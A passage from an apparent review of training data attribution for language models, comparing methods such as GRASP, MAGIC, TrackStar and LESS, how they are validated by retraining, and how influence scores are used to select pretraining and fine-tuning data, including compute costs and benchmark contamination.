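Most of the improvement came from the penalty. Without it, GRASP's document scores had an average correlation of only 0.086, lower than TRAK's. When Min and colleagues shuffled the similarities so that each pair of documents got another pair's value, the average fell from 0.361 to 0.237, which suggests that it matters which documents resemble each other.

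The pairwise part alone had an average correlation of 0.246, higher than TracIn's, even though it only compares training documents with one another and uses no information about the benchmark. Some subsets evidently produce better models for all five benchmarks, perhaps because they are more varied, and a method can predict this without identifying which data supports which ability. An LDS of 0.361 is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears for claims about a particular ability, such as logical reasoning. A more specific test would check whether the scores predict which subsets help one benchmark more than the others.

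Min and colleagues checked the effect of training randomness only on SciQ. They trained on each of 30 of the 50 SciQ subsets with three random seeds, keeping the predictions fixed. GRASP's correlation was 0.414, with a standard deviation of 0.046 across seeds, and TRAK's was 0.235, with a standard deviation of 0.041, so GRASP's lead didn't depend on one set of training runs. But the standard deviations don't include the uncertainty from having so few subsets. With 50 subsets, a correlation of 0.42 has a standard error of about 0.12. GRASP's lead on all five benchmarks is stronger evidence than the size of its lead on any one of them.

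The penalty also helped more when more data was removed. When the subsets kept 20% of the data, the plain sum's correlation with the SciQ results was −0.29 and GRASP's was 0.52. When they kept 99%, both correlations were 0.21. Interactions should matter less when only a few documents are missing, but the effects being predicted are also smaller and harder to distinguish from training noise.

### Learning to predict group effects

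Researchers can also use retraining results to train a separate model to make the predictions. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) do this with AirRep in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, starting from a small model that turns texts into lists of numbers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 subsets of 1,000 examples each, measured the losses on test questions, and trained AirRep to predict which of two subsets gives the lower loss.

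AirRep scores a subset by taking a weighted average of its examples, with much more weight on those closely related to the test question, whether positively or negatively. Adding one example therefore changes the weight of all the others. The weighting does not compare training examples with each other, as GRASP's penalty does, so it cannot directly detect duplicate texts.

On four fine-tuning datasets, AirRep averaged an LDS of 0.26, compared with 0.18 for LoGra and 0.11 for TracIn. Replacing its weighted average with a plain one lowered its LDS to 0.20. Adding similar weights to LoGra's scores hardly helped, so AirRep's advantage seems to come from training the weights and the text representations together. AirRep also worked without retraining on larger Qwen models of up to seven billion parameters, with results comparable to those of the best gradient-based methods. Sun and colleagues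 did not test it on pretraining, where the thousands of runs it learns from would take far more computation.

### Why MAGIC scores so much higher

The results for MAGIC look almost perfect by comparison. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) repeatedly removed a random 1% of the training data and predicted the loss on individual test examples. The average LDS was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on instructions and tested on MMLU questions. The best existing methods they tested scored about 0.25 for the image classifier and did no better than chance for Gemma.

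MAGIC's exact derivative only partly explains its score. The retraining also keeps the initial parameters and the data order fixed, so λ is zero. A method that predicts the average over many runs can't reach 1 on this test, because a removal affects each run differently. Ilyas and Engstrom designed MAGIC for questions about one particular model. They note that averaging accurate predictions for many separate runs would also predict the average run, but in the case of pretraining, this would require training the model from scratch many times.

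Scores from the exact derivative can also become less accurate as more data is removed. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026), MAGIC's LDS for an image classifier fell from 0.91 with 1% of the data removed to 0.78 with 5% removed. It stayed above 0.99 for a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 short passages. Some decline is unavoidable for larger removals because MAGIC also adds up fixed scores.

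These experiments hold fixed several things that change when a developer pretrains a new model. The researchers remove an example by setting its weight to zero, which leaves the other examples in the same batches and in the same order. A developer would normally fill the gap with other text and start from new random parameters. The language-model experiments also start from a pretrained checkpoint, measure only the effect of the fine-tuning data, and remove random examples instead of related ones. MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight must not make the derivative jump. Many standard training procedures fail this condition. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training for a few hundred steps first, but MAGIC then can't score the data from those steps.

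A category score for a benchmark requires only the average over its questions, and Chen and colleagues note that MAGIC can handle any weighted combination of questions in one calculation. That calculation takes three to five times as long as training. Scoring 500 questions separately would take 500 such calculations. When Chen and colleagues used only 100 calculations to score 500 questions individually, their best method reached an LDS of 0.45 for the image classifier and 0.55 for the language model, with 1% of the data removed.

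### Cheaper checks

When retraining is too expensive, researchers change the finished model instead. They may give it one extra training step on some documents, continue training on a different mixture, or make it unlearn part of the data. The three-value example shows how each of these methods can support a wrong prediction. In the example, each method starts from the finished model at θ = 3 and uses a learning rate of 0.1.

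| Check | Change in f | Apparent effect of removing 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without 1 and 2 | −1.50 | Harmful |
| One extra step on 1 and 2 | −0.35 | Helpful |
| Five more steps on 6 alone | +0.47 | Helpful |
| Three steps of unlearning 1 and 2 | +0.50 | Helpful |

Like Matlin and colleagues' unlearning test, these checks follow the same gradients as the influence scores, so they are not independent evidence about retraining.

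A single extra training step, like the one Chang and colleagues used, misses what a document contributed earlier in training and is too short for interactions between documents to build up. Min and colleagues report that GRASP's document scores track the effects of a single step well, but the scores' correlation with full retraining was only 0.086. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the one-step experiment used full gradients and not GRASP's compressed ones, but the contrast is a good reason not to substitute one test for the other.

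Continued training allows more time for interactions. In the example, θ gets close to 6 after 50 steps on the value 6, and the check then gives the right answer. A language model may never reach the parameters that retraining would produce, because it has many good parameter settings and tends to stay near the one it started from. It also keeps much of what it learned from the documents that are supposed to be missing. Continued training is the right test for a developer choosing what to train an existing model on next, but it is weaker evidence about what the original data contributed.

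The result of unlearning depends on the number of steps. In the example, f is almost at its maximum after three steps. After six, it is 1.46 lower than at the start. That happens to be close to the true effect of retraining, but more steps would lower f further. Like Matlin and colleagues' SocialIQA result, unlearning also can't show whether a model trained without the documents would have learned the same skill from other data.

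Retraining a smaller model from scratch avoids these problems, but the result applies to a large model only if the large model would respond to the change in the same way. Khaddaj and colleagues found this to be mostly true for very different datasets. To test a claim about one category, a researcher needs only two training sets, one with the category and one with other text in its place, and a few runs on each to measure the noise.

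## What high-scoring documents have in common with the benchmark

If a model does worse on the benchmark after a developer removes the highest-scoring documents and retrains it, those documents mattered. But they may have helped only because they share the benchmark's wording, format or topic, not because they taught the skill it tests. Two earlier results give some reason to suspect this. When LESS selected data for a multiple-choice test, it favoured examples with single-letter answers. The book-club pages that scored highly for SocialIQA also ranked first for moral questions on which the model did worse than guessing.

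Reading the top documents can't show how much the model learned from them, because it may have learned nothing from a page that looks relevant and a lot from one that looks irrelevant. Some researchers have therefore built training sets in which they know which documents contain the property being tested.

### Training with and without a property

Sindlinger and colleagues chose a property, such as the correct use of "himself" and "herself". To find out whether sentences with that property made a difference, they trained one model on all the training text and another with those sentences removed. Then they took the queries that only the first model got right and checked whether the highest-scoring sentences were among those removed.

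Their largest models had 356 million parameters and trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text. They studied four grammatical properties:

- reflexive pronouns, such as "himself"
- polarity items, words such as "anymore" that usually need a negation
- quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars", not "There are all cars")
- questions that keep "which" next to its noun ("Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?")

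They scored sentences with gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC (a simpler version of EK-FAC), then ranked them by the contrast between the scores for the correct and incorrect versions of each query. The last three columns of the table give the percentage of the ten highest-scoring sentences that had the property.

| Property | Accuracy, full data | Accuracy, property removed | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
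|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | 75.0 | 49.9 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |
| Polarity items | 86.0 | 54.0 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1 | 91.3 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Questions with "which" | 58.7 | 44.5 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |

K-FAC did best of the three on every property, but its success varied widely. Some of its apparent misses may be labelling errors. In a hand check of the filter for "which" questions, only 62% of the sentences it selected were correct, and the filter missed 38% of the real cases.

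BM25, the word-matching search, had a perfect score for reflexive pronouns, but this test was easy for a word search. Sindlinger and colleagues identified the relevant sentences by searching for the pronouns, and the two versions of a query differ only in the pronoun. BM25 therefore only has to find that word, and any sentence containing it counts as a hit, even if it shows little about the grammar. BM25 did about as well as K-FAC on "which" questions and worse than the best influence method on the other two properties.

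The influence scores also depended heavily on particular words. When K-FAC found a sentence with a reflexive pronoun in the largest model's training data, the pronoun matched the one in the query 96% of the time. For polarity items the figure was 79%, so a query about "anymore" sometimes returned sentences with "ever" or "at all". The model may well have learned "himself" mostly from sentences with "himself", but these results are only weak evidence that the scores detect a general rule.

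If the scores reflect learning, they should find sentences with the property more often for queries that the model learned from those sentences than for queries it didn't. They nearly always did, but the difference was small for reflexive pronouns and "which" questions. This suggests that resemblance explains a good part of the scores in those two cases.

Training on more text made only a modest difference for three of the properties. For reflexive pronouns, far fewer high-scoring sentences had the property in the larger runs, and more were only related to it, such as "The boy hurt his knee", which also links a pronoun to its subject.

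Most benchmark studies score only the correct answer. When Sindlinger and colleagues did the same, the rankings for "there" and "which" hardly changed, but those for reflexive pronouns and polarity items became much less accurate. Scoring only the correct answer can therefore miss relevant documents that contrasting it with an incorrect answer would find.

### Sentences that mention half of a fact

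Sindlinger and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts. Each fact linked two names, such as Warsaw and Poland, that appeared together in at least ten training sentences. For each fact the model knew, they removed the sentences containing both names, and those containing only one if that name was fairly rare. Accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

The second model lost 261 facts but gained 158 that the first had got wrong, so the net drop was small. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to competition between answers. For example, with Warsaw missing from the data, the model can correctly give Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. But they trained each model only once and gave the two models their data in different orders, so some of the gains and losses are probably due to chance. If a fact was lost by chance, there may be no particular sentence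 to find with the scores.

At best, 26% of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained both names, or 35% for a model trained on the mixed corpus. TrackStar did slightly better than K-FAC on facts, and both beat BM25. When a query contrasts "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany", BM25 searches only for "France", so it can't distinguish a sentence about Paris and France from one about France alone.

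With K-FAC and the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences contained only one of the names. These count as misses in the study, but the data removed before retraining also included many sentences with one name, so the retraining results don't establish whether the model learned the facts from sentences with both names or was helped by those with one. A clearer sign of error is that 22% of the top sentences, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23," had no verb. Scaling every gradient to the same length probably raised their scores, because a single name makes up much of the gradient of such a short text.

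### Fact tracing across a whole corpus

Chang and colleagues found a similar mixture when they searched all 365 million passages of their model's pretraining data. BM25 ranked a passage stating the fact in its top ten for 84.5% of the facts, and TrackStar did so for 51.5%. One extra training step on a passage raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 2.11% for TrackStar's passages and 0.83% for BM25's. Their smaller search of Wikipedia sentences showed the same pattern. However, the extra-step test favours TrackStar because TrackStar compares the same kind of gradient that the training step uses.

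For facts that appeared between 100 and 1,000 times in the corpus, close to 40% of TrackStar's top passages stated the fact. Another 40% or so matched at least part of one of the names in the fact. For a question about where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage described a professor in California called Alemayehu Mariam. The model may have used the first name to guess an Ethiopian city, so this passage could have helped it reach the correct answer, Addis Ababa, without containing any information about Shumye.

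Other results look like errors. The top passage for the city where Cadillac was founded advertised a podcast about comics. When the model wrongly gave English as the language of "Présent", one of the top passages repeated a notice that an entry was "only available in English". Chang and colleagues suspect that small similarities add up over a long or repetitive passage. Such a passage can outrank a better one whose gradient is small because the model already predicts the fact well.

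As the models grew and trained for longer, the passages TrackStar ranked highest stated the facts more often. Ruis and colleagues saw the reverse. The top 500 documents contained the answers to 55% of factual questions for their smaller model, but only 30% for their larger one. However, their sample of the pretraining data may have left out some of the documents that taught the answers.

The number of candidates also matters. Chang and colleagues measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a correct sentence always ranks first and 0.5 if the first correct sentence always ranks second. TRAK scored 0.40 when each fact had about 300 wrong candidates, but 0.001 when it searched 19.6 million sentences. A test on a small pool of documents is therefore a poor guide to how well a method works on a pretraining corpus.

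### When learning a fact lowers the score

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* uses invented facts. With real facts, it is hard to rule out that the model learned the answer from an unexpected document. In the paper's task about programming functions, the documents that describe the functions never use the format of the test questions. When Yu and colleagues added irrelevant documents in that format, TRAK failed almost completely, as we would expect if its scores depended largely on format.

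A second task involved learning rules for sorting objects, such as which queue a stalled vehicle should join. No gradient method found more than 32% of the right documents, even without distractors. BM25 did well on both tasks, but word matching was unusually easy because the invented functions had unique names and each rule had distinctive words.

TRAK and EK-FAC also did worse when more documents taught the same fact. This may be partly because the gradient of the ordinary loss, unlike that of the log-odds, shrinks for tokens the model already predicts confidently. Once a model has learned a fact, the words stating it therefore contribute very little to the document's gradient. Most of the score comes from words that are still hard to predict, which may have nothing to do with the fact.

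In one document about a sorting rule, the names of objects scored highest under the ordinary loss, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. Under log-odds, the words for the outcome scored highest, and the document rose to 12th. A document that had its intended effect on the model can therefore still get a low score.

Yu and colleagues also tested the switch to log-odds on a separate benchmark of real facts. They removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained, which is more convincing than finding documents that merely look right. With TRAK, switching to log-odds increased the drop in accuracy from 8% to 40%. Using log-odds and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC and from 7% to 23% for gradient similarity. Counting only the top tokens made little difference on this benchmark, although it had helped a great deal with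 the invented facts, so the best way to combine token scores seems to depend on the data.

### Toxic documents and harmless words

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) also got poor results from scoring whole documents. They wanted to find the text that makes language models toxic, so they trained a model with 160 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text and used the likelihood of toxic completions as the target function. A high score means that a document is estimated to make toxic completions more likely. Removing the top 10% of documents and retraining lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half the documents lowered it by 33%, but made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text.

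Many top documents contained common tokens, such as punctuation and "the", that have nothing to do with toxicity. Coalson and colleagues reduced the effect of these tokens by subtracting the scores for harmless completions, much as Sindlinger and colleagues subtract the score for an incorrect sentence. They also scored each token separately, because a long document can contain a toxic passage but be mostly harmless.

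Isolated harmless tokens got high scores, so documents with many high-scoring tokens were given priority. The tokens immediately before and after each high-scoring one were also selected, because toxic phrases usually span several words.

In a model with 410 million parameters, they measured how often at least one of 25 completions of a prompt was toxic:

| Training method | Prompts with a toxic completion |
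|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58% |
| Removing documents flagged by a toxicity classifier | 33% |
| Not training on the selected tokens | 26% |
| Training the model to avoid the selected tokens | 9% |

The 26% is better evidence about influence than the last figure, although the last figure is the study's main result. The last figure came from training the model to avoid toxic words, which could reduce toxicity even if the model had learned its toxicity from other text. In the 26% run, the model just didn't learn to predict the selected tokens, which made up about 2% of the data. Selecting tokens by influence also beat selecting them with the classifier, even though the same classifier judged the completions.

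However, the method is sensitive to its settings. When Coalson and colleagues trained the model to avoid the selected tokens, including one neighbour on each side lowered the figure from 43% to 9%, but including two on each side raised it to 45%. Documents full of repeated tokens also still ranked near the top, like the repeated notice in Chang and colleagues' results.

### Indirect evidence

A high score can be correct even when the document lacks the tested property. One test sentence reads "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves". To prefer "themselves" to "itself", a model has to link the pronoun to "patients" rather than to the nearer "couch". The training sentence "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" has no intervening relative clause, but it does show a pronoun agreeing with its subject. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* calls this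 kind of sentence indirect evidence.

Earlier studies removed the direct examples of a construction from the training data and found that models could still learn it, so the models must have learned it from something else. However, in another experiment that Sindlinger and colleagues cite, models learned how to use invented words from direct examples but not from indirect ones.

The Yale University researchers behind *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* used influence scores to find out which sentences supply the indirect evidence. They studied 15 grammatical phenomena in five models of 67 million parameters, trained on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. Their target function was based on the difference m between the log-likelihoods of the correct and incorrect sentences:

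loss = −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

The gradient weights each pair by σ(−m), which is 0.5 when the model is undecided (m = 0) and 0.007 when m is 5. Pairs that are already easy for the model therefore hardly affect the scores, which avoids one weakness of a plain average of contrasts.

For each phenomenon, the researchers set aside the sentences that contained it and removed the 60,000 highest-scoring remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the data. They then retrained the model from scratch with the same starting parameters and data order, and tested it on sentence pairs they hadn't used for scoring. For comparison, they instead removed either 60,000 random sentences with similar lengths and word frequencies or the 60,000 that BM25 ranked highest.

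Removing the high-scoring sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for all 15 phenomena in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the high-scoring sentences also lowered accuracy more than removing the ones BM25 chose. The loss was mostly limited to the phenomenon used for scoring, where the median was 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points on the others. This is strong evidence that documents without the tested property can matter, and that general similarity in vocabulary doesn't explain why.

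Grammatical structure explains the high scores better than shared vocabulary does. The Yale researchers defined each phenomenon by several conditions, such as a pronoun whose verb has a subject. For the 11 phenomena they could compare, high-scoring sentences met a larger share of the structural conditions than random sentences, by a median factor of 4.7. The high-scoring sentences shared only 1.15 to 1.33 times as much vocabulary with the test sentences as the random ones did.

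But a training sentence can share little with a benchmark question except the one word that decides the answer. The ESPN sentence contains "themselves", and a high-scoring sentence for agreement between determiners and nouns contains "those". Either match would barely affect a measure of overall vocabulary, so the experiment doesn't rule out this narrower kind of shared wording.

The test pairs also came from the same templates as the pairs used for scoring, so removing the high-scoring sentences may partly have changed how the models handle those templates, especially for phenomena they had barely learned. The largest losses were generally on such phenomena, including one where the original models were right 31% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. The filters may also have missed some direct examples, since the researchers didn't check the removed sentences by hand.

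For five phenomena, the researchers could also remove 60,000 direct examples, and this hurt performance less than removing the indirect evidence. This doesn't show that indirect evidence is more useful in general, because they chose the direct examples at random and the indirect ones by score. Comparing the highest-scoring sentences of each kind would be fairer.

### Separating wording from skill

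To separate the two explanations, researchers can begin as in the Yale experiment, by removing high-scoring documents that lack the tested property and retraining from scratch. In a second run, they instead remove low-scoring documents that match the first group in wording, format and topic. They then need to test both models on other tasks as well as the original benchmark. The table shows how removing the high-scoring documents should affect accuracy under each explanation, compared with removing the matched ones.

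| What the high scores reflect | Original questions | Same skill, new wording and format | Same wording and format, different skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested skill | Falls | Falls | Little change |
| Wording or format that the matching missed | Falls | Little change | Falls |
| Error in the scores | Little change | Little change | Little change |

A model may learn both from the same document, in which case accuracy would fall in all three columns. Little change in any column could also mean that the model can learn the same thing from other documents, so researchers should remove large groups of documents, as the Yale team did. No study described here includes all of these comparisons. The Yale experiment comes closest, but it lacks a test in a different format.

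Kou and colleagues' mathematics problems would be a good place to try this. They had high influence scores for short Python exercises, perhaps because they taught the model to reason through a task, or because their symbols and step-by-step layout resemble code. Researchers could train one model without the highest-scoring problems and another without low-scoring problems of similar notation, length and layout. They could then test both models on the Python exercises, on the same tasks in plain English with no code to write, and on exercises that only require copying or reformatting code. Fine-tuning on 17,000 examples, as in Kou and colleagues' second experiment, takes little enough computing that they could repeat each run with several random seeds.

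## Using scores to choose training data

A developer may not care why high-scoring documents help, as long as training on them raises accuracy. Whether it does depends on how the developer uses the ranking to build a training set and on what the model has already learned.

### From a ranking to a training set

The simplest rule is to keep the k examples with the highest scores. If the effects of examples are additive, no other set of k examples has a better predicted result. But similar examples get similar scores, so the selected examples can be mostly one kind of text.

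Another rule is to draw examples at random but favour those with high scores. At each draw, an example's chance of being picked is proportional to exp(I/τ), where I is its score and τ is a setting called the temperature. With τ = 1, an example that scores one point higher than another is 2.7 times as likely to be picked. With τ = 0.1, it is 22,000 times as likely, so the rule is almost the same as keeping the top k. In pretraining tests by Jiao and colleagues, the temperature could affect whether a method beat random selection.

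Developers can also change the proportions of whole categories, as Kou and colleagues did when they replaced easy mathematics examples with hard ones. Other options are to reorder the training data or remove examples that score as harmful.

### Past contribution and future value

All these rules use a score to guide the next training run, but the score describes a model that has already been trained. In the example with training values 1, 2 and 6, the value 6 has the highest score. Suppose a developer adds more copies of the 6 and retrains after each addition.

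| Copies of 6 | θ | f | Score of 6 after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −0.50 | +3.00 |
| 2 | 3.75 | −0.03 | +0.56 |
| 3 | 4.2 | −0.02 | −0.36 |
| 7 | 5 | −0.50 | −1.00 |

The second copy brings almost all the benefit. By the third, the score is negative, and with seven copies the model is no better than with one. A language model may likewise have little left to learn from the documents it has already learned the most from. Other documents may become useful only after the model has learned something they depend on.

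*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* writes the value of a data change a as Δ_f(a | θₜ, w, Bₜ), the change it causes in a benchmark measure f given the current parameters θₜ, the current mixture w and the remaining training budget Bₜ. A score from a finished model applies to the mixture that model was trained on, with no training left, so it may be a poor guide for a run that is half done or hasn't started.

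Yu, Das and Xiong (2024), in *MATES*, found that rankings changed within a single training run. They ranked 80,000 passages by how much one training step on each would help the model predict the last word of passages in LAMBADA, a language-understanding test. A Wikipedia passage about an American football player ranked second after 20,000 training steps and about 23,000th after 30,000. We would expect some of that fall from noise, since a passage near the top of a noisy ranking will usually drop when it is measured again. But they also trained small models to predict the scores from the text. Predictors fitted at one checkpoint never reached a correlation of 0.5 with the scores at other stages, while predictors that they kept updating reached about 0.7.

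### Three methods that beat random selection

In *DsDm*, Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024) used TRAK to select pretraining data. They scored 217 million passages from C4, a cleaned crawl of the web, by their estimated influence on performance on LAMBADA, SQuAD and Jeopardy! trivia questions. They computed the scores with models of 125 million parameters and trained larger models on the selected passages. On 15 other benchmarks, a model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 38.3%, compared with 36.3% for the same model trained on random passages. Reaching 38.3% with random passages took a larger model and twice as much compute.

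Two methods that chose text by its resemblance to Wikipedia, books and selected web pages averaged only 35.6% and 35.2%. They did no better than random selection even when Engstrom and colleagues gave them the same three target tasks as DsDm. DsDm's gains were mostly on benchmarks similar to those tasks. Accuracy on NewsQA, a reading test, rose from 7.5% to 15.6%, but accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations of a text, fell from 44.9% to 42.3%.

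*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) does the same for fine-tuning. It first trained a model briefly on a random 5% of the candidate examples. It then compared every candidate's training step with the gradients of a few benchmark questions at four checkpoints, and kept the 5% that scored highest. With Llama-2-7B, the selected data beat random data by 2.6 to 3.7 points on three benchmarks, and also beat data chosen by BM25 or by the similarity of the model's internal activity. On one of the three benchmarks, it beat the full dataset. Data selected with Llama-2-7B also worked well for a larger Llama model and for Mistral-7B.

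MATES updates its scores during pretraining because the passages that help a model most change as it trains. Every 10,000 steps, Yu and colleagues took a sample of passages and measured how one training step on each passage affected the model. They trained BERT, a small language model, to predict these effects and used its predictions to choose the data for the next stage. The table gives average accuracy on nine benchmarks for a model with 410 million parameters.

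| Selection method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 44.5 |
| LESS | 44.6 |
| DsDm | 44.9 |
| Removing texts with similar meanings | 45.2 |
| Quality ratings learned from GPT-3.5 | 45.2 |
| MATES | 45.8 |

The errors that Yu and colleagues report for each benchmark imply a standard error of about half a point for an average. MATES's lead over random selection is probably real, especially since a one-billion-parameter model showed a similar gain of 1.1 points. Its lead over the two methods that don't use influence scores could be due to chance.

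### Comparisons with stronger alternatives

In each of these studies, researchers tested a method they had invented. DATE-LM, a benchmark by Jiao and colleagues, gives a more independent comparison. For pretraining, they applied the same random sampling rule to every method's scores, so differences in the results couldn't come from using different rules. They continued training a one-billion-parameter model from two checkpoints and averaged its accuracy on seven benchmarks.

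| Selection method | From step 10,000 | From step 30,000 | Computing, relative to random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.7 | 49.8 | 1 |
| BM25 | 47.5 | 50.3 | 1 |
| Similarity of internal activity | 47.5 | 50.2 | 4.3 |
| Gradient similarity | 47.6 | 50.3 | 11 |
| MATES | 47.8 | 50.1 | 1.13 |
| Classifier for educational value | 47.7 | 50.6 | 1.07 |

Every method beat random selection, but the gaps between the methods are no larger than the likely sampling error. Gradient similarity used eleven times as much computation as BM25 and got practically the same result. The classifier doesn't use the target task, yet it was close to the best method from the first checkpoint and was the best from the second. Jiao and colleagues reported each method at its best temperature. Random selection has no temperature to tune, which may partly explain why it did worse. Each run lasted only 200 steps, so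 updating the scores could do little to help MATES.

The fine-tuning results conflict more directly with the original results. Xia and colleagues used Llama-2-7B, while Jiao and colleagues used Llama-3-8B and a newer pool of examples.

| Selection method | MMLU (Xia) | BIG-Bench Hard (Xia) | MMLU (Jiao) | BIG-Bench Hard (Jiao) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 38.9 | 60.2 | 65.6 |
| BM25 | 47.6 | 39.8 | 59.5 | 62.5 |
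| Similarity of internal activity | 45.0 | 36.7 | 61.2 | 65.9 |
| LESS | 50.2 | 41.5 | 60.0 | 64.2 |

In the newer test, LESS did slightly worse than random selection on both benchmarks, and a weighted version of activity similarity did best, scoring 62.4% and 66.9%. On GSM8K, LESS again matched random selection. The newer model may have had less to learn from any of the data, or the newer pool may have contained more examples that obviously suited the benchmarks, which would help simpler methods. These results can't separate the two explanations because the model and the pool changed together.

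The results were similar for removing harmful examples. Jiao and colleagues mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary conversations and measured how well each method ranked the unsafe ones first, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With an eight-billion-parameter model, LESS scored 0.63, and Wildguard, a classifier built to detect unsafe text, scored 0.83. When they added safe refusals of harmful requests, LESS's score fell to 0.37, while Wildguard's barely changed, at 0.82. A developer who relied on LESS would have deleted many of the refusals, which train a model to be safe.

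DATE-LM doesn't include selection by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. This method needs no gradients. A developer scores every text and keeps either those with the highest perplexity or, as one baseline in *ZOIF* (2026) does, those in the middle of the range. In *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024), LESS consistently beat the other methods when they all trained on the same amount of data, and perplexity came closest to it.

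*PPL-Factory* (2026) describes influence-based selection as better than simple rules for choosing reasoning data, but compute-intensive and hard to transfer between models. Xia and colleagues' results with Mistral-7B are a counterexample to the claim about transfer. PPL-Factory's perplexity method beat several methods that need more compute, including GraNd and EL2N. Those two measure the size of an example's gradient or error rather than whether the example helps on a benchmark, so beating them is little evidence against influence scores.

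### Charging for the scores

Most of these comparisons give every method the same amount of training but don't count the compute used for scoring, which can be large. Suppose a developer keeps a fraction r of a pool and trains on it once. Scoring computes a gradient for every candidate in the pool, while training computes one only for each selected example. If both use the same model, scoring takes about 1/r times as much compute as training, or 20 times as much when the developer keeps 5%.

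In Yu and colleagues' test, pretraining the 410-million-parameter model took 6.35 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. Selecting its data with LESS took another 240 × 10¹⁹ and raised its score by 0.1 points. Using that extra computation to train a larger model for longer on random data would almost certainly have helped more.

DsDm reduces the compute needed for scoring by using small models, but it still needs a lot. Engstrom and colleagues put it at 1.2 billion passes through a 125-million-parameter model, each on 1,024 tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter and token, that comes to about 9 × 10²⁰ operations. Their 1.3-billion-parameter run on the selected data took 2 × 10²⁰ operations and matched a run that took 4 × 10²⁰, so scoring used more than four times the compute it saved on that run.

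The scores could still save computing overall, because the developer can reuse them. Five such runs would save as much computing as the scoring used. Training a single model of about 2.8 billion parameters would also save that much, if selection still halved the computing needed. It might not, because a larger model needs more text, so the developer would have to accept lower-scoring passages.

A fair comparison gives every method the same total compute, so a developer who selects data at random can use the compute saved on scoring for more training, a larger model or a search for better data proportions. MATES does well on this test, at least against random selection. Its scoring made up only 11.5% of the compute for the one-billion-parameter model, and it matched the accuracy of random selection with 43% of the total compute. LESS does poorly with only one target task. *Compute-Constrained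 Data Selection* found that LESS needed about 20 tasks sharing the same saved gradients to beat ordinary fine-tuning with equal compute.

Newer methods are designed to score examples with less computation. *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (2026) reuses old gradients, and *ZOIF* estimates influence without computing gradients. But these methods also have to outperform BM25 and trained classifiers, which already need very little computation.

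### Selecting for the test

Even at equal cost, a gain on the target benchmark may not mean that the model has learned the skill. The training document with the highest score for a question could be a copy of that question. For a copy, the loss gradient is −∇f, so its score is

∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

When a test question is scored as a training example for itself, the score is always positive if H has only positive curvature. No other gradient of the same size, measured with the same curvature correction, gives a higher score, and a reworded copy of the question should score almost as high. A developer who chooses training data by score can therefore end up choosing the test questions, unless the model already knows them so well that their gradients are tiny.

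Reworded copies of benchmark questions are common in training data. In *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all of OLMo 3's fine-tuning data and 1% of its pretraining data for such copies, using a language model to judge the closest matches and checking a sample by hand. They found at least one copy for every MBPP problem and for 76% of problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. OLMo 3's developers had filtered out benchmark questions, but such filters usually look for matching words and miss rewordings.

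Engstrom and colleagues looked for leaks from DsDm's target tasks by searching C4 for exact matches. They found and removed six LAMBADA questions, but the search would have missed reworded ones.

Selecting training data by influence score can make a small amount of contamination much worse. Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are equivalent to any given MBPP problem. If a developer keeps the 5% of examples with the highest scores, and all the equivalent examples are among them, their share rises to 80 in 10,000. Spiesberger and colleagues didn't use influence scores, so how often this happens is unknown.

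To measure the effect of the copies, they fine-tuned OLMo 3 on copies of half of a benchmark's questions, then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. The related benchmark was TrueDetective for MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories, and HumanEval for MBPP.

| Training data | Questions in training | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, no extra training | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
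| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR, rewritten copies | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| MBPP, no extra training | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP, rewritten copies | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

Accuracy rose by about 20 points even on MuSR questions that had no copies in the training data, but it hardly changed on TrueDetective. The model apparently learned how to answer MuSR questions without getting better at detective stories in general. A smaller amount of copied data had a similar effect. When rewritten copies of half of MuSR made up 5% of 10,000 fine-tuning examples, accuracy on the other half was 11.4 points higher than after training on clean data.

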